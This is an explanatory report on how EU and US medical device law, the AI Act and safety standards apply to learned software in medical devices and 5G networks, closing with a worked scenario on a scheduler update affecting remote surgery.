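A component's legal status depends on its intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or treatment. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it. Intended use also matters under US law, which does not count software as a device if it only transfers, stores or displays medical data. This exclusion does not cover software that interprets the data.

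| Learned component | Likely status | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter on a hospital server | Medical device | The filter's manufacturer |
| Compressor on a chest patch | Part of the patch | The patch's manufacturer |
| Link adaptation in the patch's radio chip | Part of the patch | The patch's manufacturer, who must control the chip supplier |
| Scheduler in a hospital's private 5G network | Network equipment | The hospital, through its own risk management |
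| Scheduler in a public network | Network equipment | The operator, under telecommunications law |

A scheduler's regulatory status can depend on how it is marketed. If an operator sold one specifically to enable remote surgery, it might become an accessory to a medical device, and the MDR also applies to accessories. An operator that advertises only "low latency for demanding customers" avoids this, even if its scheduler handles the same surgical traffic.

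### What the FDA expects of learned software

The FDA has two main guidance documents on learned software, and only one is final. The other, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft from January 2025 that recommends what a manufacturer should submit for approval. Manufacturers can use it to prepare, but it is marked "Not for implementation". According to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the recommended submission includes a device description, performance validation and a risk management plan. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds validation on representative groups of patients and monitoring for drift after sale. The FDA's website still listed the document as a draft in mid-2026, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its planned guidance.

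A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which would be slow for a model that its developers retrain several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve such changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. The FDA reviews it together with the device. The law firm Foley & Lardner, in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dates the first final guidance on these plans to December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

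For the alarm filter, a plan might allow retraining on recordings from new hospitals, provided each version misses none of 6,000 dangerous rhythms. Extending the filter to children would probably fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

The value of such a plan depends on its tests. Four retrainings a year with a fresh test each time would take 24,000 dangerous rhythms, which a 500-bed hospital would need five and a half years to record. Reusing the old test would require less data, but developers could gradually fit the model to it. Even with fresh tests, if all four versions had miss rates right at the limit and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 19%. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts as well as the miss rate.

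Outsiders can seldom check how thoroughly a manufacturer assessed a device's security. Mitra and colleagues examined the public summaries of devices with machine learning and found that, for over 65% of the devices, the summary described either no security assessment method or an inadequate one. They also found that assessments often overlook connected equipment from other companies. In their earlier analysis of 15 devices, 11 were vulnerable to false data that an attacker could introduce through such equipment.

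### What the FDA expects of the wireless link

FDA's *Radio Frequency Wireless Technology in Medical Devices* (2013) is final guidance, but it predates 5G. It consists mostly of recommendations to device manufacturers, although it also refers to binding quality rules that require them to include wireless risks in design validation. Since February 2026, those rules have been based on ISO 13485, an international quality management standard.

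The FDA recommends that manufacturers assess what latency and probability of losing information are acceptable, along with access to the network and the priority of different signals. It sets no numerical limits, so the maker of a heart monitor has to derive them from the harm that a lost alarm could cause. The FDA warns that a mobile network good enough for voice may not be adequate for alarms, continuous heart traces or real-time control of treatment. It also advises manufacturers to consider whether a function should be wireless.

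The manufacturer should explain in its submission how the design delivers data correctly and on time, and what protects the alarms it carries. The submission should also cover coexistence, the ability to work near other radios. Many medical devices use the same unlicensed frequencies as Wi-Fi, and FDA's *Wireless Medical Devices* notes that unlicensed transmitters must accept interference from a band's primary users. The manufacturer should test the device among the number and type of radios expected nearby, including other units of the same device, and report the distances, transmission powers and pass criteria. Passing the usual test for electromagnetic interference is not enough because, as the FDA points out, the standard behind it, IEC 60601-1-2, exempts the band in which the device's own radio operates.

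A coexistence test result applies to one environment at one time. Suppose 20 chest patches pass the test on a hospital network whose scheduler always gives their data priority. If the hospital's supplier later retrains the scheduler to favour video calls, the result no longer applies to the ward, even though the patches and the surrounding radios have not changed.

The FDA expects manufacturers to manage wireless risks throughout a device's life and to look for patterns in failures, such as repeated faults at one site. Manufacturers must also investigate the cause of a wireless malfunction and correct it. A label telling the hospital to provide a good network is useful, but the FDA says warnings cannot replace safety measures in the design.

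### Two European laws for one device

In the EU, both the MDR and the AI Act apply to many medical devices. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device.

The alarm filter meets both conditions. The MDR puts software that monitors vital signs in its second-highest class when changes in those signs could put the patient in immediate danger, and a notified body must assess devices in that class. The manufacturer has to show that the filter is safe and performs as intended, and state what kind of network it needs. The AI Act adds duties on training data, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Neither law sets a maximum miss rate, so the manufacturer has to propose and justify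 one.

The manufacturer can cover both the MDR and the AI Act in one technical file and follow the MDR's assessment procedure. The AI Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it.

### The dates and the dispute over scope

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), except for the January 2028 end of the transition period, which is inferred from the period's stated length of 18 months.

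| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical digital infrastructure |
| 27 January 2028 | End of the period in which notified bodies for medical devices may assess AI without a separate designation under the AI Act |
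| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by the timeline's last update in October 2026.

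The law also has a grace period that lets a manufacturer keep selling a model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design, as long as it lawfully sold even one unit before the new rules applied. It is unclear whether retraining the same neural network on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, a manufacturer could avoid work by leaving a filter unchanged, even when the patients on the ward no longer resemble those in the filter's training data.

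Medical devices may still be removed from the scope of most of the AI Act. During the negotiations, Parliament proposed moving them to Annex I Section B of the Act, where sector laws would contain the AI requirements. Machinery did move there, so factory robots are now regulated differently from surgical robots. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe regretted that devices did not move, because it wanted one set of rules under device law. The campaign group Health Action International had opposed the move in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would still be called high-risk but would no longer have meaningful high-risk obligations.

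The same dispute continues in a separate reform of the MDR. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the public health committee largely kept the proposal. In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so as of 5 December 2026 the AI Act's high-risk rules were still due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

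Germany's association of testing companies, the TÜV-Verband, warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticised the member states' position on the reform for reducing independent testing. Some of its members earn money from such tests, and MedTech Europe's members would save money if fewer were required. For patients, which law applies probably matters less than whether the AI requirements in device law are as strict as the AI Act's and in force by the time the AI Act's requirements stop applying.

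### Standards that carry these duties

Manufacturers usually meet general legal duties by following more detailed standards. ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, set its own limits for acceptable risk, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep checking its estimates after sale. A companion document on machine learning, BS/AAMI 34971 from 2023, applies the same process to problems such as unrepresentative data, drift and excessive trust in a model's output. For the alarm filter, the manufacturer would also have to consider the hazard that nurses check patients less often because the ward has become quiet. ISO has been preparing an international companion, ISO/TS 24971-2.

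IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical software. The highest of its three safety classes, class C, covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail, so a low measured miss rate cannot move the alarm filter into a lower class, although an independent safeguard outside the software can. The standard also regulates "software of unknown provenance", such as a bought-in library, for which the manufacturer must specify requirements and track known faults. A pretrained model fits this category awkwardly, since its supplier may not be able to list the heart traces that the model gets wrong. A second edition has been in preparation for years, and drafts have proposed two levels of rigour instead of the three classes.

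IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms, including those sent over a network. It distinguishes systems that only inform staff about alarms from systems that staff may rely on, which must detect and signal a broken connection. The strictest kind also has the nurse confirm the alarm. The standard classes software that weighs information and decides about alarms as an "intelligent alarm system" and requires the manufacturer to explain its behaviour to users. These rules deal well with a crashed alarm filter or a lost connection, but less well with a filter that suppresses an alarm by mistake.

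IEC 80001-1 is the only one of these standards written mainly for hospitals. It covers how a hospital should manage the risks of connecting medical devices to its computer network, including the risks of later changes. Its first edition, from 2010, introduced responsibility agreements, in which the hospital, device manufacturers and network suppliers record who does what. For a learned scheduler in a private 5G network, such an agreement could require the supplier to notify the hospital of each retraining. The standard is voluntary in most countries, and a hospital cannot force a public network operator to sign an agreement.

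### How regulators are admitting telesurgery

Regulators have begun to allow telesurgery, but little of what they asked about the network is public. In June 2026, Digi.no's *Kirurg opererte pasient 240 mil unna* reported that a Chinese surgical robot had received the CE mark, which allows it to be sold throughout the EU, and called it the first of its kind on the market. The headline describes an operation over 5G on a patient 2,400 km away. A surgical robot needs a certificate from a notified body to carry the mark, but these bodies don't normally publish their assessments. Any latency limit or fallback the notified body required for this robot does not appear to be public.

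In the US telesurgery study, the surgeon Vipul Patel operated from AdventHealth Celebration in Florida on 25 October 2026. His patient, a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer, was about 35 miles away at AdventHealth Minneola with a qualified surgeon beside him. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) calls it the first such operation between two US hospitals.

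Patel used MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot under an investigational device exemption. The exemption permits a clinical study but is not FDA approval of the robot for telesurgery, according to EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026). The study measures network performance, cybersecurity, alarms and fallback procedures as well as surgical results. The FDA must have accepted the study plan, but it keeps such applications confidential, so its conditions for the link are unknown.

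The 35 miles add only about 0.3 milliseconds of delay in fibre each way. Ten earlier operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, were a harder test because the cities are more than 7,000 miles apart. Light in fibre needs at least 56 milliseconds each way to cover that distance, nearly three times the 20 ms limit that ETSI gives for remote surgery. The study may eventually show which limits the FDA accepts in practice. AdventHealth cautioned that one case cannot show how the system performs in general.

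### A scheduler update during a surgical service

Suppose two European hospitals use a certified robot for telesurgery over a public 5G network, and the network operator's contract promises 99.9999% availability. The operator then installs a retrained scheduler that carries 10% more data. Before the update, the network caused the robot to stop about once in 10,000 hours. After it, a rare traffic pattern delays the robot's commands by 30 milliseconds about once in 50 hours, and each delay triggers a safe stop. For operations lasting two and a half hours, the rate rises from one stop in 4,000 operations to one in 20.

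**Who has to assess the update?** The operator will test the scheduler's capacity and stability, but neither the MDR nor FDA guidance requires it to consider the patient. The robot's manufacturer has to manage the risks of a poor connection, but it doesn't control the scheduler and may not know about the update. An FDA change plan would not cover the update, because it applies only to changes to the manufacturer's own device. If the hospital follows IEC 80001-1, it should assess the update, but only a contract can ensure that the hospital hears about it beforehand.

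It is unclear whether AI in a base station is high-risk under the AI Act. A base station is radio equipment, one of the product types through which AI can become high-risk. But under the amending law, an outside assessment that concerns only radio spectrum or interference does not count, so the AI probably does not qualify on that basis. It could still qualify under Annex III, which covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure.

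Under the European Union's amended definition, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for performance optimisation unrelated to safety are excluded, unless their failure would endanger health. The exclusion may therefore not cover a scheduler that its supplier says only improves performance. In an earlier example, the network was allowed to cause one stop every ten hours if a prepared surgeon stood by, but only one every 1,000 hours otherwise. A scheduler that caused one stop every 50 hours would be acceptable with the surgeon there and dangerous without one. Whether it legally counts as a safety component could therefore depend on staffing in an operating room that the network operator has never seen.

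Arguably, no scheduler counts as a safety component. The AI Act's original recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems the infrastructure can function without, but a mobile network needs a scheduler to function. A court or the Commission would have to decide which reading applies.

If the operator markets the scheduler for surgery, making it high-risk, the operator may take on the provider's legal duties. The original supplier must then normally provide documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it had clearly prohibited turning its product into a high-risk system. An operator that buys under such terms could be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

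Neither the operator's availability report nor US rules on reporting network outages would reveal the problem. Thirty milliseconds of downtime in 50 hours is an availability of 99.99998%, with one-sixth of the downtime the contract allows. The US rules generally concern outages of at least 30 minutes.

With four remote operations a week, the hospitals would see a stop about every five weeks and might suspect a loose cable. If the robot's manufacturer collected records from 50 such services on the same network, it would see about ten stops a week, but it would still need the network operator's logs to connect them with the update.

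The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. According to its recitals, manufacturers are not liable for faults in internet access, but a product that fails to stay safe when it loses its connection can be defective. If a surgical robot lost its connection and stopped in a dangerous position, the patient could have a claim against its manufacturer, but a claim against the hospital would be more likely if the robot stopped as designed and no surgeon was there ready to take over.

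A claim against the operator is harder, because the operator kept its contractual promise on availability and has no contract with the patient. The supplier can argue that the scheduler was not defective, because it did what its specification required. It is also unclear whether a paid surgical connection with guaranteed latency counts as "internet access" under the directive. In the United States, the outcome would depend mainly on state law and the contracts. In any jurisdiction, the patient would have to link an injury to a delay of 30 milliseconds, and the evidence may be gone if the operator deletes its detailed logs after a few days.

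The hospitals could close much of this gap with contracts that require the operator to give notice of every scheduler update, limit the number of interruptions, make no changes during operations and keep logs for years.
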